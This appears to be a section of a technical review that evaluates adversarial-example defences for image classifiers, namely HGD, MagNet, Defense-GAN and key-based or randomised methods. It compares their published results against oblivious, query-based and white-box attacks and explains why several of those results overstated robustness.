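Jalal and colleagues suggest that the generated pairs help because they are not copies of training images. Adversarial training alone had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set but only about 90% on the test set.

Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the other two classifiers' accuracy by 14 and 22 points, but the Robust Manifold Defense's by only one. Athalye and colleagues list a larger budget that barely helps the attacker as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, which make an attack fail without the model being robust. The small drop could reflect real robustness, but the table's only attack is PGD, and running it for 100 steps would not necessarily reveal obfuscated gradients. The 96.26% accuracy against PGD is therefore not a firm estimate of accuracy against the strongest attack.

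A defence can also avoid relying on a fragile classifier by removing it. Alirezaei and Tasdizen's system instead searches a single generator once for each class, but it leaves the attacker with usable gradients. Under white-box PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3, it kept 85.8% accuracy on MNIST and 36.9% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with the 92.0% and 71.7% they quote for adversarial training.

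## Tests with attacks that were not aimed at the defence

The geometric argument cannot show how well these defences work, so the evidence for them has to come from tests. Most of the results in the original papers come from attackers who did not design their attacks around the defence, but the papers use different labels for these attackers. The table matches those labels to the terms used here.

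| Defence | Label in the paper | What the attacker has | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | White-box | The classifier's gradients, but no knowledge of the denoiser | Oblivious |
| HGD | Black-box | Only another classifier, and no knowledge of the denoiser | Black-box, by transfer |
| MagNet | Blackbox | All the classifier's parameters, but none of the defence's | Oblivious |
| MagNet | Graybox | Everything except the defence's parameters | Grey-box |
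| Defense-GAN | Black-box | 150 images and the answers to queries | Black-box, by transfer from a substitute |
| Defense-GAN | White-box | The classifier and the defence, with all parameters | White-box |

Labels for attackers still vary. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that look at web pages, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who does not know the defence. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against this attacker but 8.3% against one who took the compression into account. A reader who assumed the usual meaning of "grey-box" would think the 40.0% came from a harder test.

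### HGD on ImageNet

Liao and colleagues tested HGD on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Their oblivious attacks were FGSM against Inception v3, and four-step FGSM against Inception v3 and two other networks together. For the black-box test, they ran one-step and four-step FGSM against Inception v4, which they had not used to make training examples. The table gives accuracy over both attacks in each test, with L∞ budgets on the 0–255 scale.

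| Defence | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| HGD, feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| HGD, logits-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
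| HGD, class-label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

At the smaller perturbation budget, the logits-guided denoiser's accuracy was about one percentage point lower than on clean images. At the larger budget, its accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than that of ensemble adversarial training, then the leading defence for large images. The pixel-guided denoiser also helped against the black-box attacks, although it had failed against the oblivious ones.

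The oblivious test favoured HGD, because the denoiser was trained on examples from both of the attacks used in the test. The black-box test is fairer because its examples were made on a network that was not used to make the training examples, although the attack methods were the same as in training. The adversarially trained network was not attacked directly either. The attacks were made on the ordinary Inception v3, which has different parameters, so the examples had to transfer.

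The attacks were also fairly weak. The undefended classifier kept more than 14% accuracy, and quadrupling the budget hardly changed this. By comparison, the C&W attack reduced the undefended classifiers in MagNet's tests to 0% accuracy.

The class-label-guided denoiser was slightly more accurate on images attacked at the smaller budget (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%). The reason may be the "label leaking" that Liao and colleagues describe, in which an FGSM example carries information about the label that the attacker used to compute the gradient. A denoiser trained on such examples with their correct labels could learn to pick up this information, which a clean image doesn't contain.

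### The NIPS 2017 competition

HGD also faced attacks that other people had written. Google Brain organised a competition for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, in which teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. Kurakin and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs that suited ImageNet classifiers and kept them secret from the teams.
2. They split the photographs into batches of 100 and gave each batch an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16, chosen at random.
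3. Every attack program altered every batch. If a change exceeded the budget, the organisers pulled it back within the limit.
4. Every defence then classified all the altered images. Its score was the share it labelled correctly, averaged over all attacks.

The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The attack programs could not query the defences. The HGD team came first with a score of 0.9532, and the next team scored 0.9235. HGD was also faster, taking a median of 51 seconds per batch, compared with 126 for the runner-up.

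The winning team trained a separate feature-guided denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the four sets of logits. Two of the classifiers had already undergone ensemble adversarial training. One of these, an Inception-ResNet v2, resembles the organisers' best baseline, which scored 0.7729 without a denoiser. The entry therefore improved a good deal on adversarial training alone, but its score doesn't separate the gain from denoising from the gain from averaging four models. The team also trained its denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, a broader set than in the main experiments, consisting mostly of many-step attacks on several networks at once.

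The winning entry did much worse in its worst case than on average, classifying only 11.8% of images correctly against the attack that worked best on it. The second-, third- and fourth-placed entries classified 25% to 29% correctly in their worst cases. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from an entry that came 24th.

One bad result has little effect on the average score. The winner gave 691,044 correct answers and scored 0.9532, which implies about 725,000 attempts, or 145 attacks on each of 5,000 images. The organisers left out attacks that crashed or ran out of time. The winner therefore made about 34,000 errors, and its worst attack caused about 4,400 of them, or 13%. The average describes what happens if an attack is picked at random, but a real attacker who could try several would keep using the one that worked.

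Targeted attacks, about two-fifths of the submissions, also raised the average because they were much weaker than untargeted ones. The best targeted attack produced the target label 40% of the time, while the best untargeted attack caused an error 78% of the time.

Kurakin and colleagues consider a contest less conclusive than a proof, but a much better simulation of real security than an evaluation by the defence's own inventors. That seems right for attackers who know nothing about the defence. HGD did well on average against many attacks that its designers had not written. But the teams submitted their attacks before they could study the final defences, so the contest could not test those defences against attackers who had studied them.

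Transfer attacks have also improved since 2017. The HGD team won both attack tracks with a momentum method, which carries part of each step's direction into the next so that the attack depends less on the details of one network. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, made attacks on one standard network and tested them on an undefended network of a different design. The momentum method fooled it 13.7% of the time. Computing the gradients on copies of the image seen from random angles raised the success rate to 49.3%. A defence that withstood the attacks of 2017 might do worse against newer ones, even if the attacker still knew nothing about it.

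### MagNet under standard attacks

The table gives Meng and Chen's results against DeepFool and three versions of the C&W attack, all run as oblivious attacks. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The L0 version of C&W is designed to change as few pixels as possible, however large each change is. MagNet's accuracy here counts rejected adversarial examples as correct.

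| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, L∞ | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| C&W, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| C&W, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| C&W, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet blocked nearly all of the C&W examples on MNIST without having seen any attack in training. This is much stronger evidence for the defence than its 100% scores against FGSM on MNIST, because those FGSM attacks were weak. Their budgets were only 0.005 and 0.01, compared with the usual 0.3, and the undefended classifier still had 96.8% and 91.1% accuracy against them.

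The scoring rule matters most on CIFAR-10. MagNet scored 99.9% against FGSM at a budget of 0.025, but the classifier labels only 90.6% of clean images correctly, so some of that score probably comes from rejected images. Under this rule, a larger attack can also give a better score. MagNet's accuracy against a many-step attack rose from 76.3% at an L2 budget of 0.25 to 83.3% at double that budget, presumably because the detectors caught more of the altered images.

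### An L1 attack that did not know about MagNet

MagNet's success depended on which standard attack the attacker chose. Lu and colleagues used EAD, short for elastic-net attack on deep neural networks, which adds a term to the C&W attack:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong by the margin $\kappa$. With $\beta = 0$ this is the C&W attack. The L1 term favours changing fewer pixels. After each step, the attack cancels any change no larger than $\beta$ and shrinks the others by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, changes of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.30 become 0, 0 and 0.20.

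Like Meng and Chen, Lu and colleagues made the examples on the undefended classifier and then submitted them to MagNet. They used 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. At its best setting, EAD got past MagNet 90.2% of the time on MNIST and 79.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the C&W attack. The MagNet they trained was weaker than the published one, which may explain C&W's high success rate on CIFAR-10. This does not account for EAD's advantage over C&W, since both were tested on the same system.

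These are the best results over many values of $\kappa$, and an oblivious attacker would not know which value to choose. A follow-up with three of the same authors, *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (Hsu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), reported MagNet's accuracy at each margin. The table gives some of its results, with $\beta = 0.1$ for EAD.

| Margin, κ | MNIST, C&W | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-10, EAD |
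|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 11.7% | 50.3% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 12.1% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 45.3% |

On MNIST, an attacker could have defeated MagNet on most images with almost any margin. The margin mattered more on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under EAD rose to 90.4% at a margin of 80.

Lu and colleagues attribute EAD's success to its removal of unnecessary changes to unimportant pixels. Meng and Chen's own results had suggested this weakness, since the L0 version of the C&W attack, which also concentrates its changes, was the most successful of the three versions on both datasets. However, EAD's changes were also larger by the L2 norm, averaging 2.80 on MNIST, compared with 1.48 for C&W, and 0.81 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.13. Size can't be the whole explanation, because raising $\kappa$ also makes C&W's changes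 larger, and beyond a certain point MagNet stops more of the attacks. The size of EAD's changes by the L1 norm is unclear, because several of the published L1 values are smaller than the L2 values for the same examples, which is impossible if both are plain norms.

Strengthening MagNet against the C&W attack did not reliably help against EAD. On MNIST, two extra Jensen-Shannon detectors cut EAD's best success rate from 90.2% to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoders raised the rate to 94.3% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10, even though it made MagNet better at stopping C&W examples. Training the autoencoders with an L1 loss did not solve the problem either.

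Hsu and colleagues tried another detector. It uses a conditional image generator to estimate how much information the classifier's answer before reconstruction gives about its answer afterwards. At a margin of 15 on MNIST, it raised accuracy under EAD from 9.7% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10 it added at most 3.8 points.

Carlini and Wagner had already defeated MagNet by using knowledge of its design. EAD showed that an attacker could defeat it without knowing that it existed, the setting in which MagNet had seemed strongest.

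### Defense-GAN against a substitute classifier

In Defense-GAN's black-box tests, the attacker trains a substitute classifier on 150 images and on synthetic images labelled by the target classifier, then uses the substitute to make FGSM examples. Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers with two substitutes, at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the eight combinations. For Defense-GAN, the range includes both classifiers trained on original images and classifiers trained on reconstructions.

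| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3–80.5% | 20.7–51.3% |
| Defense-GAN | 88.4–93.6% | 37.2–60.8% |
| MagNet | 46.3–75.7% | 30.2–54.8% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 11.2–98.4% | 26.2–77.9% |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN was the most consistent of these defences across classifiers. The results of adversarial training varied enormously. It beat Defense-GAN for two of the four classifiers on MNIST and for three of the four on Fashion-MNIST, but for one classifier it did worse than no defence. The adversarial training used only one-step FGSM examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training with PGD.

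Defense-GAN's low accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is partly due to the size of the attack. Samangouei and colleagues note that an attack budget of 0.3 makes these images hard even for a person to classify. For one classifier, they report Fashion-MNIST accuracy of 88.4% at a budget of 0.1, 74.9% at 0.2 and 51.3% at 0.3. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 93.1% over the same range.

In the Defense-GAN paper, with the same classifier, budget and search settings on MNIST, the defence had 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 91% to 93% under the black-box attack. This should have raised suspicion, because knowing more should not make an attacker less successful. The white-box gradients were probably of little use to the attacker.

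The comparison with MagNet is not a fair test of the complete system. The baseline in the Defense-GAN paper is a reformer, with no mention of detectors, and the perturbation budget was at least 30 times larger than in Meng and Chen's FGSM tests on MNIST. MagNet relies on its detectors to stop such large changes. For one combination of classifier and substitute, the reformer alone reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 67.6%. The results suggest that Defense-GAN repairs heavily altered digits better than this reformer does, but they don't show how many of those digits the full MagNet would have let through.

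### Why the results cannot be ranked

Figures such as MagNet's 99.5%, Defense-GAN's 93.6% and HGD's 75.2% are not a sound basis for ranking the defences, because the tests differed in almost every respect.

| | HGD | MagNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
| Attacker | Oblivious or black-box | Oblivious | Black-box |
| Largest FGSM budget, 0–1 scale | 0.063 | 0.01 on MNIST, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 | 0.3 |
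| Other attacks | Four-step FGSM | Many-step FGSM, DeepFool, C&W | None |
| Counts as correct | The right label | The right label or a rejection | The right label |

HGD's figure is the lowest mainly because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the classifier gets only 76.7% of clean photographs right. HGD lost very little of that accuracy at the smaller budget. MagNet's C&W results have no fixed budget, because the C&W attack searches for the smallest change that works at a given margin. Counting rejections as correct would probably also have raised Defense-GAN's score, since its reported accuracy leaves out its detector.

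### How recent papers present these results

Some recent summaries still repeat the original claims without mentioning the later attacks. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, the entries for all three defences largely follow the original abstracts and mention no attack that defeated them. The survey's summary table also contains errors. It gives Defense-GAN a best result of 49.3% on CIFAR-10, although the original paper did not test on CIFAR-10 and the same row lists only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It also lists PGD among the attacks that HGD covers, but Liao and colleagues tested only FGSM and its multi-step version. The confusion may have arisen because they abbreviated their pixel-guided denoiser as PGD.

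*Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) summarises the three defences as if they worked, and *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) presents HGD as the solution to error amplification. Liang and colleagues also list HGD among defences without saying that it failed against attackers who knew about it.

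Other recent work is more careful. *MANI-Pure* (2025) notes that the limited quality of generated images and vulnerability to adaptive attacks held back Defense-GAN and similar methods. *Keep It Real* (2025) concludes from the field's history that defences often look more robust than they are until someone tests them with strong attacks tailored to them.

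## Tests with attackers who train a copy of the defence or only query it

An attacker who doesn't know a defence's parameters can still train a copy of the defence or query the real system. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder was meant to protect it against attacks developed on a copy.

### MagNet's test with eight autoencoders

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders, trained with a loss that rewards disagreement among them. The attacker ran the C&W attack on the classifier with one of the eight in front of it. The defender then used one of the eight to clean the resulting images.

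| Autoencoder the defender used | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The one the attacker had used | 0.0–0.1% |
| One of the other seven | 90.5–94.1%, average 92.6% |
| A random choice from all eight | 80.3–81.7%, average 81.1% |

The 81% in the last row mainly reflects how often the attacker guesses the wrong autoencoder, and it follows almost entirely from the other two rows. The defender uses a different autoencoder from the attacker's seven times out of eight, and seven-eighths of 92.6% is 81.0%. The same calculation gives 46% with two autoencoders and 92% with 100.

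Each attack in this test tried to fool only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen wrote that an attacker who cannot predict the defender's choice would have to fool the whole collection, but they did not test an attacker who tried to.

The test also used examples that were unlikely to transfer. The C&W attack, as published, handles a single network, so Meng and Chen removed MagNet's detectors. With the detectors gone, they considered it unfair to use high-margin examples, which the detectors are meant to catch, so they set the margin $\kappa$ to 0. At that setting the attack only has to raise the wrong class's score to match the highest of the others, so a slightly different autoencoder can easily restore the correct answer.

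### Thirty-two copies against sixteen

Carlini and Wagner tried the attack that this test had left out. They trained the MNIST version of MagNet from its published code and rebuilt the CIFAR-10 version from the paper's description. The defender had 16 autoencoders. The attacker trained 32 others, without access to the defender's, and searched for a single change to each image that would get past all 32:

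$$\text{minimise} \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\; -\kappa\Big) + d \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\; 0\big)$$

Here $x' = x + \delta$, $R_j$ is the attacker's $j$th reformer, and $D_j$ is the score of the $j$th detector, with threshold $\tau_j$. The first sum adds up the C&W loss over all the reformers and is lowest when the classifier assigns the target class $t$ to every repaired image. The second sum is zero when no detector rejects the input, and including it lets the attack handle detectors and reformers together. The constants $c$ and $d$ weight the two sums against the size of the change $\delta$.

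Carlini and Wagner allowed for some differences between the attacker's copies and the real defence by setting $\kappa$ to 1 and choosing thresholds that rejected 1% of clean images. The defender's MNIST detectors rejected 0.1%, so an example that passes the attacker's stricter thresholds will probably pass the defender's too.

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 change, undefended | Mean L2 change, MagNet | Increase |
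|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |

The average changes are taken over the first 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. Meng and Chen had tested only untargeted attacks, which are easier to carry out. In a set of examples covering each pair of digits, only the attempt to turn a 7 into a 6 failed to transfer.

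In their conclusion, Carlini and Wagner put the increase at about 30%, a rough figure for MagNet and two other defences, including the GAN-based APE-GAN. The increases for MagNet alone were larger, but they may overstate its protection because Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of copies, the margin or the thresholds, and they expected better settings to produce smaller changes.

### Why secret parameters did not help

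An attacker can find an input that the defender's networks will mishandle without knowing their parameters. The attacker's autoencoders have the same design and training data as the defender's, and differ mainly because training starts from random values. A change to the input that fools 32 of the attacker's autoencoders at once tends to exploit features they have in common, which the defender's 16 autoencoders share.

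The linear classifier from the beginning shows how an attack on one copy can fail while an attack on many succeeds. It had 1,000 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and gave an image a score of 2. Suppose each autoencoder adds its own random +0.2 or −0.2 to every weight, and the image still scores 2 with each autoencoder. The attacker may change each input by 0.03.

| Attack made on | Typical fall in score, copies attacked | Typical change in score, an unseen copy |
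|---|---|---|
| One copy | 6 | about 0.2, up or down |
| The average of 32 copies | about 3 | a fall of about 3 |

In a single copy, the random part of each weight is larger than the shared part, so an attack on that copy mostly follows the random part and has almost no effect on other copies. Averaging 32 copies cancels most of the random parts, so the attack follows the shared part and lowers an unseen copy's score from 2 to about −1. Real autoencoders are not linear, but the example shows how Meng and Chen could see almost no transfer between individual autoencoders while Carlini and Wagner saw almost complete transfer from 32.

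Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who claims grey-box security to make adversarial examples on a copy of the specific defence. An attacker without the parameters can mount stronger attacks than transferring examples from the undefended classifier.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

Training a copy requires the defence's design and suitable data. An attacker without these can query the system, and if it returns scores as well as labels, can estimate which changes will help. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA, or simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, for this. Let $J(x)$ be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that a negative value means an error. Each step of the attack works as follows:

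1. Draw a random list $v$ with an entry of +1 or −1 for each pixel value.
2. Query the system at $x + hv$ and $x - hv$, where $h$ is a small number.
3. Compute the estimate $\hat g = \dfrac{J(x+hv) - J(x-hv)}{2h}\, v$.
4. Average the estimates from many random lists, move the image in the direction that lowers $J$, and pull it back inside the budget.

To see why this works, write $g_k$ for the true gradient with respect to pixel value $k$. For small $h$, the fraction is close to $\sum_k v_k g_k$. Multiplying it by $v_i$ gives

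$$\hat g_i \approx g_i + \sum_{k \neq i} v_i v_k\, g_k$$

The products $v_i v_k$ are equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the unwanted terms cancel on average. Averaging them out takes many queries because an ImageNet photograph has so many pixel values. In a trial of an undefended ResNet-50 on 100 images, with an L∞ budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy under SPSA was 29% with 256 estimates per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. A network with no defence could therefore appear 29% robust because the evaluator made too few queries.

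Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps in their main tests, so a full run takes more than 800,000 queries per image, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. They were measuring robustness and did not try to save queries.

SPSA is especially useful against cleaners that are hard to differentiate through, because it needs only their output. For an ImageNet classifier with JPEG compression in front of it, accuracy at a budget of 2 was 15% under transferred PGD examples and 0% under SPSA. PixelDefend cleans an image by searching nearby for one with a higher likelihood under a generative model, and this search, like Defense-GAN's, is hard to differentiate through. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10% on 100 images.

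Query attacks can still require a lot of computation, because every query runs the defence's search again. At Defense-GAN's 0.68 seconds per reconstruction, 800,000 queries made one after another would take more than six days for a single image. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged this problem with PixelDefend and suspected that an attack using more computation would find further adversarial examples.

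### True risk and measured risk

These results led Uesato and colleagues to distinguish a model's true adversarial risk from the risk that a particular attack measures. If $A(x)$ is the altered image that the attack finds within the budget, the two are

$$R_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{measured}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(A(x), y)\big]$$

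The measured risk cannot exceed the true risk, because $A(x)$ is one of the images over which the maximum is taken. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence can lower the measured risk by making errors rarer or by making them harder for the attack to find, and the measured risk alone is not enough to tell which.

In an oblivious test, which used adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier, HGD kept 75% accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 2. White-box PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, so the oblivious test had missed errors on 75% of the images, and SPSA was not needed to find them.

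An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had similar accuracy under both attacks, 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA, which supports the view that PGD had found most of the errors within the allowed perturbation.

### Attacking HGD by queries alone

Later researchers tested whether an attacker could defeat HGD without its parameters. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) attacked it using 1,000 ImageNet images and up to 10,000 queries per image. Their L2 budget corresponds to a typical change of about 8 in each pixel value on the 0–255 scale. They averaged the query counts over successful attacks only.

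| How the attacker chose directions to test | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 46.0% | 3,526 |
| Random directions | 50.3% | 3,569 |
| Random directions, biased towards another network's gradient | 51.4% | 2,858 |
| Random low-resolution patterns | 83.7% | 2,230 |
| Low-resolution patterns with the same bias | 89.6% | 1,784 |

HGD appears to have slowed the simpler attacks. Random directions succeeded 97.7% of the time against an undefended Inception v3, with an average of 1,309 queries, but only about half the time against HGD. Adding a gradient borrowed from an undefended network did little by itself to raise the success rate, which fits HGD's good results against transferred attacks. Restricting the random directions to low-resolution patterns raised success to more than four-fifths under the same query limit. Such patterns have only 7,500 values to estimate, compared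 with roughly 270,000 for the full image.

With more queries, an attack came close to the white-box success rate. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) fooled HGD on 95.5% of the images that HGD had classified correctly, with an L∞ budget of 0.031. Every change within that budget also fits within Cheng and colleagues' L2 budget, so a larger budget does not explain the higher success rate.

NATTACK searches for a distribution of adversarial examples. At each step it draws 300 altered images, measures how close each comes to fooling the system, and shifts the centre of the distribution towards the better ones. The default limit of 600 steps allows 180,000 queries, and Li and colleagues adjusted the settings for images that were hard to attack. On ImageNet, the attack took about 71 seconds per image, compared with 4 seconds for a white-box method. Hiding HGD's parameters therefore makes an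 attack slower and easier to notice, but gives little protection if the attacker can make enough queries and see the scores.

### What a secret key can add

Other defences use an actual secret key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), the attacker knows the architecture and training data and can observe the system's answer to any input, but lacks the key to the system's secret transformation. Without the key, the attacker cannot exactly calculate the gradients that most attacks need.

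The objection to secret-key defences is that an attacker can often do without the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) gives an example from ImageNet. An earlier defence scrambled small blocks of each image with a secret key and trained the classifier on the scrambled images. Its accuracy under attack was 66.95% in its original test, but 10.06% when the attacker trained a copy with a guessed key. The guessed key was almost certainly wrong, but the copy was similar enough for the attack to work on the original.

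Their own version keeps most of a pretrained network and retrains only its first and last layers on scrambled images. With one key, its accuracy was 71.98% on clean images and 70.65% on adversarial examples made with a guessed key at an L∞ budget of 4. Examples made on the original undefended network lowered accuracy further, to 64.74%. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the guessed-key attack was probably not the strongest available.

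In a further test, MaungMaung and colleagues let the attacker average gradients over several copies with different keys. The success rate on correctly classified images rose from 8.5% with one copy to 14.8% with five. This is still low, but the test used at most five copies, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 32 against MagNet. MaungMaung and colleagues call for more tests with adaptive attacks.

A key can still limit the damage from a successful attack. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a defence that gives different systems different keys. An attacker who can query one system can still build adversarial examples for it, but the paper reports that these no longer transfer to a system with another key. It acknowledges that separate keys would be impractical for cheap mass-market devices. MagNet's autoencoders might have offered similar protection, but attacks on 32 of them transferred to the rest.

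However, attackers can discover some secrets through queries. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that adds the same secret random numbers to every output. An attacker can find these numbers by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### What random choice can add

MagNet may be easier to defeat if it chooses a new autoencoder for each image and the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a randomised system that labels an image correctly with probability $p$ does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$.

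If an adversarial example fools only one of MagNet's eight autoencoders and the system picks one at random on each try, it withstands a single try with probability 7/8, but withstands all of ten tries only 26% of the time and all of twenty only 7%. With a fixed autoencoder, repeating the example would not change the result. Choosing at random once per session limits this problem as long as the attacker cannot keep opening new sessions.

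Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness made three published defences robust. They reused the same random numbers for every input and repeated the PGD attacks. The results were nearly the same for two of the defences, though one of these, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, needed at least about five copies. The measured robustness of the third, a purifier based on a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two noise patterns brought it back to 83%. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from the voting or cleaning itself, and the rest required very little randomness.

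## Tests with attackers who know the whole defence

A white-box attacker has the parameters of both the cleaner and the classifier. The success of a standard attack then depends mostly on whether useful gradients pass through the cleaner. They do for HGD, and existing methods broke it. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean each image with a long search, which defeated standard attacks and made both look robust for a time.

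### Running standard attacks through the cleaner

Athalye and Carlini took HGD's published code and trained models, treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and ran ordinary PGD on it. With an L∞ budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, this reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, whereas oblivious attacks at the same budget had left it at 75.2%. A targeted version of the attack produced the chosen wrong label every time. Uesato and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 0% with half that budget.

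Liao and colleagues criticised defences that only make gradients harder to use, because such defences leave the classifier's errors in place. HGD's gradients remain usable, so its weakness was easy to find.

Athalye and Carlini also argued that resisting oblivious attacks is of little use. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker in earlier work to show that some defences fail against even an extremely weak attacker. Many published defences already resist such attacks, so resisting them is little evidence that a new defence is robust. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attackers also tend to fail against black-box ones.

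HGD only partly fits that last point. Query attacks defeated it without access to its parameters, but it also won a contest against attacks written by other teams. Uesato and colleagues, who broke it, still considered it progress against black-box attacks. The disagreement is mainly about which attackers a defence should be designed to stop.

APE-GAN, another cleaner from 2017, failed in the same way. Its cleaning network learns to repair adversarial images by training against a discriminator on FGSM examples. Carlini and Wagner ran the C&W attack on the cleaner and classifier together and succeeded on every image. The defence raised the average L2 change they needed from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

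To find out why, they measured distances from the original images. The attacked images were 4.3 away on average, and APE-GAN's repaired versions were 5.8 away. The repair also made faint lines from the attack more pronounced. The paper does not explain why both distances are larger than the averages above, so only the comparison between them is informative. HGD also moves images further from their originals, but in a direction that helps the classifier, whereas the attacker chose the direction in which APE-GAN moved them.

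### Defense-GAN's own white-box tests

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN against white-box attackers using FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.3, a version of FGSM that starts with a small random step, and the C&W attack. With Defense-GAN, accuracy on MNIST was between 91.6% and 98.9% across these attacks and four classifiers. With MagNet's reformer, tested without detectors, it was between 2.1% and 19.1%. Under the C&W attack, the reformer gave lower accuracy than no defence for three of the four classifiers.

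The table gives some of the MNIST results. The last column repeats the black-box test, in which the attacker made the FGSM examples on a substitute classifier. All the Defense-GAN figures are for classifiers trained on reconstructed digits.

| Classifier | No defence, white-box FGSM | MagNet reformer, white-box FGSM | Defense-GAN, white-box FGSM | Defense-GAN, white-box C&W | Defense-GAN, black-box FGSM |
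|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7% | 19.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 91.4–93.1% |
| B | 2.2% | 8.2% | 95.6% | 91.6% | 88.4–90.6% |
| C | 33.1% | 16.3% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 92.2–93.6% |
| D | 3.8% | 9.4% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 91.6–92.7% |

The C&W attack did more damage on the CelebA photographs, where the defended classifiers' accuracy was between 74.7% and 82.1%, compared with 4% to 7% for the undefended classifiers.

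These results look excellent, but they don't show whether adversarial examples are rare or merely hard for these attacks to find.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues call one cause of such hidden errors obfuscated gradients. Researchers already used the term "gradient masking" for any model that lacks gradients useful to an attacker. Obfuscated gradients are the cases in which the design of the defence makes this unavoidable. They distinguish three types:

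- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The cause may be a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, or numerical instability.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from a defence that makes random choices. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as a search with hundreds of steps.

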